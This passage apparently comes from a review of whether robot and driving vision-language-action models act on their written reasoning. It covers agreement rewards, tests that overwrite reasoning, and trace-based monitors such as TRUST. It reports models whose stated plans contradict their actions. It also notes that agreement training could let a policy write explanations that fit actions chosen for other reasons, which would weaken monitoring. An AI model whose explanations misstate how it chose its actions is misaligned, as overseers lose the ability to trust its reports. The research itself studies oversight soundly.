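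The researchers then freeze this network and train a small one to choose starting noise for the action head that leads to chunks matching the text. For each training example, the system generates eight chunks and scores each one:

reward = −(movement error) + λ · exp(−d/τ)

The movement error combines the differences in translation, rotation and gripper state. The distance d is the number of pixels between the stated waypoint and the gripper's position in the predicted image. λ sets the weight of the term that depends on d, and τ sets how quickly that term shrinks as d grows. Training raises the probability of noise samples whose chunks scored above the average of the eight chunks. At run time the robot generates one chunk and uses no simulator or outside judge.

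The robot's motion matched the text more closely. The gripper did what the text specified in 91.8% of cases, up from 69.8%, and the average position error fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimeters. The waypoint error fell from 6.0 to 0.5 pixels, but that figure comes from the predicted images, which also supplied the reward, so it may overstate the improvement in real motion.

Success rates improved less. The following results are from VLABench and from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks:

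| Training | VLABench | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 39.2% | 68.6% |
| Movement text | 44.3% | 72.9% |
| Movement and waypoint text | 47.5% | 73.5% |
| Both texts, reward for matching the movement | 49.3% | 74.6% |
| Both texts, both rewards | 51.8% | 75.5% |

Adding the text accounts for 8.3 of the 12.6 points gained on VLABench and 4.9 of the 6.9 on RoboCasa. The rewards for agreement added the other 4.3 and 2.0 points. With about 500 attempts per version on each benchmark, the margin of error on a difference between versions is 5 to 6 points, so chance could explain the gains from the rewards.

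The rewards may partly have taught the policy to imitate the demonstrator more precisely. The text used in this stage came from the demonstrations, and software had derived it from the demonstrated motion, so an action that matched the text also matched what the demonstrator did.

A test with corrected text is more informative on this point. On two difficult VLABench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the policy's reasoning when it was wrong. With these corrections, the policy trained with the rewards succeeded in 66% of attempts at inserting a flower and 52% at handling a chemistry tube, compared with 52% and 40% for the policy trained without them. If each figure comes from 50 attempts, as in the main tests, neither difference is conclusive alone, but both favor the policy trained to match its text. Without corrections, the rewards raised success only from 24% to 26% on the flower task and from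 22% to 30% on the tube task, as one would expect if wrong plans were the main problem.

Judging from the published percentages, CoRAct succeeded in 50 of 90 attempts across three real-robot tasks, and π0.5 in 35. On the real robot, small prediction modules filled in the movement and waypoint, which was faster than having the policy write them token by token. Zhang and colleagues have not yet extended the method to subgoals or long plans, which are harder to check against a single chunk of motion.

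### What other rewards for agreement achieve

Driving researchers have used such rewards for longer. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that sometimes wrote that the car should stop at a sign and then accelerate, but planned a path on which the car stopped and never moved again. Its developers added a reward that was 1 when both the speed and the steering matched the text, and 0 otherwise.

| Training | Quality of reasoning (0–5) | Agreement with the path | Path error | Close encounters |
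|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for agreement added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reward for safety added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning improved the text but made the car less likely to follow it. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the car's actions made the car more likely to follow its reasoning and reduced the path error. It didn't reduce close encounters, which required a separate reward to prevent them.

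In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed rules with a trained critic. The critic also checks whether the reasoning fits the scene, because they consider agreement with the action too weak a test of faithfulness. In about 20,000 driving scenarios, the model trained with the critic planned a path that matched its written justification 71.1% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. In one case, the model rewarded only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up. The critic-trained model's path error was about 4% larger. Gemini both labeled the critic's training data and graded the final test, so the match rate may favor the critic-trained model.

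Agreement can also rise because the text changes while the motion stays the same. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score how well a subtask description fits a movement. It then sampled several pairs of descriptions and movements, and trained the high-level policy to prefer the description from the best-scoring pair to the one from the worst. The motions were about as accurate as with ordinary supervised training. This method can make a robot's account of its actions more accurate, but the robot may still reach for the wrong can and describe that movement correctly.

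Two other methods reward the result of the reasoning, which can improve control, but they don't directly check whether the robot did what it wrote. *RoboAlign* (2026) rewards a trace by the fraction of action tokens that match the demonstration before the first error. If the first six of ten match, the accuracy score is 0.6, whatever the trace contains. *AtomVLA* (2026) uses a world model to predict where a chunk of actions would lead and compares the prediction with recorded images of the end of the subtask and the final goal.

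Such training can also weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared driving models with the general models they were built on. Training for driving lowered accuracy on questions about cause and effect by 2 to 34 percentage points, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to the choice of rewards.

### Why following a plan is harder to learn than writing one

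A vision-language model learns a great deal about plans in pretraining. Its data includes many descriptions of people doing tasks such as putting groceries away, so a few robot demonstrations are enough to teach it the right format for a plan. But pretraining teaches it nothing about the motor commands of a particular arm. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this difference, and training on only ten tasks was enough for their own policy to write perfect plans for those tasks.

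Motion needs more varied examples because the same words can require different movements. How the arm should move to pick up the butter depends on where the butter is, what is next to it and where the gripper starts. On the nine new combinations that both of the larger datasets allow, the unchecked policy succeeded in 23% of attempts after training mostly on basket tasks and 43% after training on all of LIBERO-100. Better plans may account for some of that rise.

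A robot that picks up the wrong object may be able to pick up either one, so lack of practice can't fully explain the error. The new combinations start from the same scenes as tasks in the training data. If the policy has always seen one scene paired with soup and tomato sauce, it can learn to fetch those two from the image alone. When its plan then calls for soup and butter, it still sees the image it associates with the old task. The same shortcut would explain why policies tested on LIBERO-Plus tended to carry out the original task after researchers changed the instruction.

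Wu and colleagues suggest that training on more varied tasks can itself hurt performance, because a policy with more skills has more motions to choose from in any scene, including motions that don't fit its plan. The unchecked policy succeeded on the ten familiar tasks 92% of the time when trained on those tasks alone, 86% with the added basket tasks and 89% with the full dataset. The drop from 92% to 86% is larger than chance would explain, though less practice on each task may also have contributed.

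The data needed depends on which explanation is right. If the robot lacks skill, it needs more demonstrations of each movement. If it relies on the image instead of the plan, it needs recordings that pair the same scene with different plans and motions, so that only the text determines which motion is right. Contradictory traces like those in ARC's training are easier to produce, but they don't show the policy which new action would carry out the plan.

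## Whether the stated reasoning is what produced the action

A policy's stated reasoning is causally faithful if it produced the action. A robot can do exactly what its text describes even if the text played no part in choosing the movement. Suppose a policy writes "pick up the soup" and then picks up the soup. If it chose the movement from the camera image alone, it would have picked up the soup whatever it had written.

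Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. Success rates don't measure faithfulness. Training on reasoning traces made ERVLA more successful even though it acted without writing any. A policy that does write traces could benefit from its training in the same way and still ignore the text when it acts.

Reasoning can be faithful, in the sense that it produced the action, and still be wrong. When the ECoT policy labeled a hammer as the screwdriver and reached for it, the mistaken label may well have caused the movement. Researchers also use "faithfulness" in different ways. Wu and colleagues try to close a "faithfulness gap" between a plan and its physical outcome, which concerns whether the robot follows its plan.

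### Acting on part of the trace

One test, called early answering, stops the policy partway through its trace and makes it act on what it has written so far. If the action is the same as with the full trace, the policy didn't need the rest of the text for that action.

Duan and colleagues used this test to compare Fast ECoT with ordinary ECoT. Let A be the action after the complete trace and Aᵢ the action after only the first i fields. Their action-faithfulness score is

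AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. If stopping early changes the sideways movement by 0.2 and the downward movement by 0.1, and nothing else, the score is 0.3. A higher score means that the action depended more on the missing text.

Over 1,000 steps on LIBERO, Fast ECoT scored about the same as ECoT at most stopping points, where a lower score means that the action was closer to the one the policy chose with a full trace. Fast ECoT scored slightly lower just before the object list, possibly because it reads object positions from the previous step. The asynchronous version generally scored lower still. The score was also notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning. Duan and colleagues suspect that the policy kept OpenVLA's learned ability to act without reasoning.

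A high score shows that the text influences the action, but the text may still be false. A policy that wrongly writes "the cup is below" and therefore moves down would score well. The policy may also act differently only because half a trace is unfamiliar. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned the policy without reasoning dropout, so this stage of training did not deliberately include incomplete traces. The average can also hide a few important moments, such as the choice between two cups, among many steps where the image alone determines the movement.

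### A chain from observation to action

Foutter and colleagues propose a stricter standard, developed for driving. Their model first describes the scene (z₁), then justifies what the car should do (z₂), names a maneuver (z₃) and plans a path (a). If a fallen tree blocks the road, the description might mention the tree and an empty lane beside it. The justification would explain why the car should go around the tree, the maneuver would be a lane change, and the path would take the car into the other lane.

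In a perfectly faithful policy, each step depends only on the one before it:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

To test this, researchers have to intervene, which means overwriting a step and observing what follows. For the maneuver, the requirement is

p(a | do(z₃ = z′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z′)

where do(z₃ = z′) means that the researchers set the maneuver to z′, whatever the policy would have written. If they change "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the camera image must not be able to pull it back into its lane. If they overwrite an earlier step, the change has to carry through the later steps to the path.

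Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a working robot. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the curb is, so the network also needs the image to plan a safe path. A more practical standard would require the text to determine which maneuver the car makes, but let the image help determine how the car carries it out.

#### Five checks

Interventions are hard to use as a training objective, so Foutter and colleagues check finished traces instead:

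1. The scene description fits the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the scene description.
3. The maneuver follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the maneuver.
5. The path does what the justification says.

A trace has to pass all five checks. The last one catches errors that a vague maneuver label would hide. For example, if the justification is a need to slow down on a bend and the maneuver is labeled "speed adaptation", a path that speeds up might fit the label but not the justification.

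Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy would pass every check, given perfect judges. But an unfaithful policy could pass them too. It could compute its path directly from the image and also write a sensible description, justification and maneuver that happen to fit that path. Overwriting the text would then not change the path.

The proof also assumes that each step is a sensible interpretation of the one before. Without that assumption, a faithful policy could fail the first check. For example, a car that misread a sign, wrote down the misreading and braked because of it would fail, even though its text produced the action. The checks therefore partly measure whether the reasoning is correct.

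#### The human comparison of Alpamayo models

To find out whether better driving comes with better reasoning, researchers used 200 samples to compare the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the explanation had changed and whether it fit the scene. Separately, the researchers recorded which version planned the more accurate path.

The later version's steering improved most reliably when its explanation was also better. But steering also improved when neither explanation fit the scene, and when the annotator preferred the earlier explanation. When the two explanations were similar, accuracy in the direction of travel improved about equally whether or not the reasoning fit the scene.

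This is weak evidence about whether the stated reasoning produced the driving. The 200 samples fell into six categories, so some comparisons use few cases. When the path improves but the explanation stays the same, the model may have become better at carrying out the same plan. The comparison shows that driving can improve without better reasoning, but it does not show that the model ignores its text.

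#### Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues rewarded agreement between text and path using a critic called Pinocchio, which performs all five checks. Pinocchio is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on 40,000 driving examples labeled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the examples contained deliberately inserted contradictions. On 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent cases equally, was 87% overall.

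All the models below started from the same imitation-trained model, and the one trained with Pinocchio also received a reward for accurate paths. They learned from American driving data and took this test on about 20,000 German scenarios:

| Training | Traces that passed all five checks | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
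| Reward based on swapping in other reasoning | 43.9% | 4.20 m |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The improvements of 4% and 18% in the abstract are Pinocchio's leads, in percentage points, over the model rewarded for expert-like reasoning and the model rewarded only for accurate paths, respectively. Pinocchio's advantage came from the two checks that involve the path, while the model rewarded for expert-like reasoning did better on the two that involve the scene description.

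These scores measure consistency, and the researchers did not overwrite the trained models' reasoning to see whether their paths changed. The reward based on swapping, the only one that used interventions, raised consistency barely more than the reward for accurate paths did. It could still have made the path depend more on the text, but consistency scores alone can't show that.

In a final test, Gemini added hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars to images of 66 scenes, then judged whether the model responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path. The Pinocchio-trained model did so in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three). This is the reported 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few scenes the difference could easily be chance. The Pinocchio-trained model responded to the hazard in its path in about 21 scenes, so in most of them its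 text didn't properly account for the response.

### Overwriting the reasoning in driving models

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the interventions that Foutter and colleagues left out. They gave four driving models edited versions of their own reasoning and kept the images the same. Any new wording might shift the path a little, so they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning:

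effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase

They compared each effect with the effect of blanking the model's cameras. The table shows the effects for three of the models on the same set of real driving events, as percentages of the camera effect. The second column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side, left or right, that the text had stated.

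| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.2% | 19% | 14% |

AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its text, but changing what the text said changed the path only modestly. Checking only whether the two matched would therefore overestimate how much the reasoning controlled the car. Changing the text's meaning affected Alpamayo 1.5's path more, but the path ended on the side named in the text less than half the time.

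That last figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because Manalu and colleagues used only the sideways position of the path's endpoint. A car that moves slightly to the right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it started, so they would have counted this as a contradiction.

They also erased the object named in the reasoning from the camera images. The new reasoning no longer treated the object as present, so the reasoning did depend on the images. But the new path didn't always match the new reasoning.

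Other driving studies found even weaker effects. Chembu and colleagues inserted different reasoning for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The model planned nearly identical paths as long as it had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing reasoning barely lowered planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot. As Manalu and colleagues point out, that study trained separate models with and without reasoning. Its results show that a model can learn to plan without reasoning, but they don't show that a model trained with reasoning ignores it.

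### The same tests on robot arms

Evidence from robot arms is scarcer and comes mostly from simulation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, tested a 0.9-billion-parameter policy that writes a plan at the start of each episode and a short status report before each action chunk. The policy completed all 40 LIBERO episodes with its own plan, 24 with an empty plan and 22 with a plan for a different task.

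The plan clearly affects this policy's performance, but the test doesn't establish that the policy uses the plan's meaning. An empty plan lowered performance almost as much as a contradictory one, so much of the loss may have come from giving the policy an input that never appeared in training. Counting how often the robot carried out the contradictory plan would have helped show whether the policy was following the plan's meaning or failing because the input was unfamiliar.

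Removing both the plan and the status report lowered the success rate to zero. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, this also changed the position from which the action head reads the network's output, so the failure is only weak evidence about the reasoning itself.

Several groups have tested DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy that writes a new reasoning trace before each block of ten actions. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports 97.0% success on the LIBERO benchmark with reasoning and 93.8% without it. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a much smaller difference, with 93.0% success when the policy used its own trace and 92.7% when the trace was empty.

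*When Reasoning Helps Action* describes a more detailed test on 100 LIBERO-Plus episodes. The policy succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. Reversing one type of claim in the reasoning, such as whether the gripper held an object, gave success rates between 87% and 91%. None of these rates differed from the original 86% by a statistically significant amount.

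The edits changed the robot's gripper command from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited action chunks. But the changes had no clear relation to the meaning of the text, and gibberish changed the gripper command more often than reversing the stated action did.

The same study compared unedited traces with how the robot's fingers moved. When a trace stated an intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved the right way in the next chunk 9% of the time and the wrong way 15% of the time. In the other 76%, they moved no more than two millimeters. Many of those cases may be harmless, because a robot can write "grasp the pot" while its arm is still approaching and close its fingers several chunks later. This delay is a harder way to explain the movements in the wrong direction.

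When Trinh and colleagues gave the same policy an instruction with the wrong object names, a correct trace recovered more than half of the lost success, and all ten tasks improved. This is the clearest evidence from a robot arm that the meaning of a trace can control behavior. The trace didn't fully override the instruction, though. Success remained 38 points below normal, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points they had predicted before the test.

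### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the tests change different things. Deleting a trace tests whether the policy needs it, while replacing it with a false one tests whether text can change the action. Even if a policy works without its reasoning, false reasoning may still do harm. Alpamayo 1.5's path, for example, hardly changed when the text was removed but shifted when the text described a different decision.

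The effect of a wrong trace also depends on what other information the policy has. In the main test by Trinh and colleagues, only the trace named the right goal. In their initial tests of a wrong trace with a correct instruction, the policy lost 19 points on LIBERO's goal suite but only 3 to 6 points on the other three suites. The average loss over all four suites was about 8 points, which is close to the smallest loss that a test with 100 episodes can detect.

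The answer can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In the model that Lin and colleagues tested, false reasoning traces ruined the turn decisions but barely changed the planned paths, which depend on details that the text leaves out.

Training affects how much a policy uses its text. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 model they tested had learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture but was also trained with reinforcement learning. Inserting a decision from another scene had about seven times as large an effect on Alpamayo 1.5. Ordinary imitation data does little to make a network rely on its trace, so ARC's developers added contradictory examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a strong connection between text and action, since DeepThinkVLA was also trained with it and lacked one.

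A policy's architecture determines the routes by which information can reach the action, but not which of them the policy uses. ORION, the fourth model in the driving study, plans from an internal vector rather than from its written reasoning, and reversing its stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. AutoVLA generates text and actions in one sequence, so the text can directly affect the actions, yet rewriting its stated decision had less effect than it did in the Alpamayo models, which use a separate action head.

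### Using traces to diagnose and monitor a robot

After a failure, a trace suggests what to investigate, but reading it can't show whether correcting the reasoning would have changed the action. Suppose a robot told to pick up a screwdriver picks up a hammer instead, and its trace labels the hammer a screwdriver. The developers can return to that moment in a simulator, correct the label and let the policy act again with the same random noise. If the robot now reaches for the screwdriver, correcting the reasoning was enough to fix the choice. If it still reaches for the hammer, the developers should look at how the policy turns text and images into motion.

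A trace may also contain warning signs even if it doesn't cause the action. CoTinyVLA's status reports include the number of the current step, which sometimes jumps backward. On one LIBERO suite, this happened in 0.8% of action chunks in normal operation and 13% after Lee and colleagues emptied the plan. Blocking a camera that the robot didn't need for those tasks left the rate almost unchanged. Software could detect these jumps without needing the task's outcome. But the unmodified policy failed only once in 80 episodes, so Lee and colleagues couldn't test whether the jumps predict ordinary failures.

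*When Reasoning Helps Action* also presents TRUST, a separate model that reads the camera images and the unfinished trace and estimates whether the completed reasoning will be correct. On Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST flagged 86% of the traces that Claude Opus 5 judged incorrect and 10% of those it judged correct. About a quarter of the traces were incorrect, so roughly 73% of the warnings were justified. If only 2% of traces were incorrect, the same error rates would make about 85% of the warnings false alarms.

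TRUST can also steer the model toward better reasoning as it writes:

| Policy | Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Correct traces | 75.9% | 90.0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Collisions in 300 difficult driving clips | 15.3% | 10.7% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Correct claims about the grasp | 69.3% | 90.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Success in 1,509 robot-arm episodes | 78.9% | 78.3% |

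The monitor was about equally accurate on both policies, but correcting the text made only the car safer. A supervisor who relied on DeepThinkVLA's improved traces would have felt more confident in a robot that failed just as often. Developers therefore need to run interventions on each policy before using its text as a safety check. The monitor should also examine the planned motion, because a correct sentence can accompany a dangerous movement.

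Training a policy to make its stated reasoning match its actions could make monitoring harder. A contradiction, such as a car that writes "yield" and speeds up, is a useful warning. A reward like Pinocchio's discourages such contradictions, but a policy can also satisfy it by writing explanations that fit actions it chose for other reasons. Contradictions would then become rarer even if the text had no more influence on the car's actions than before.
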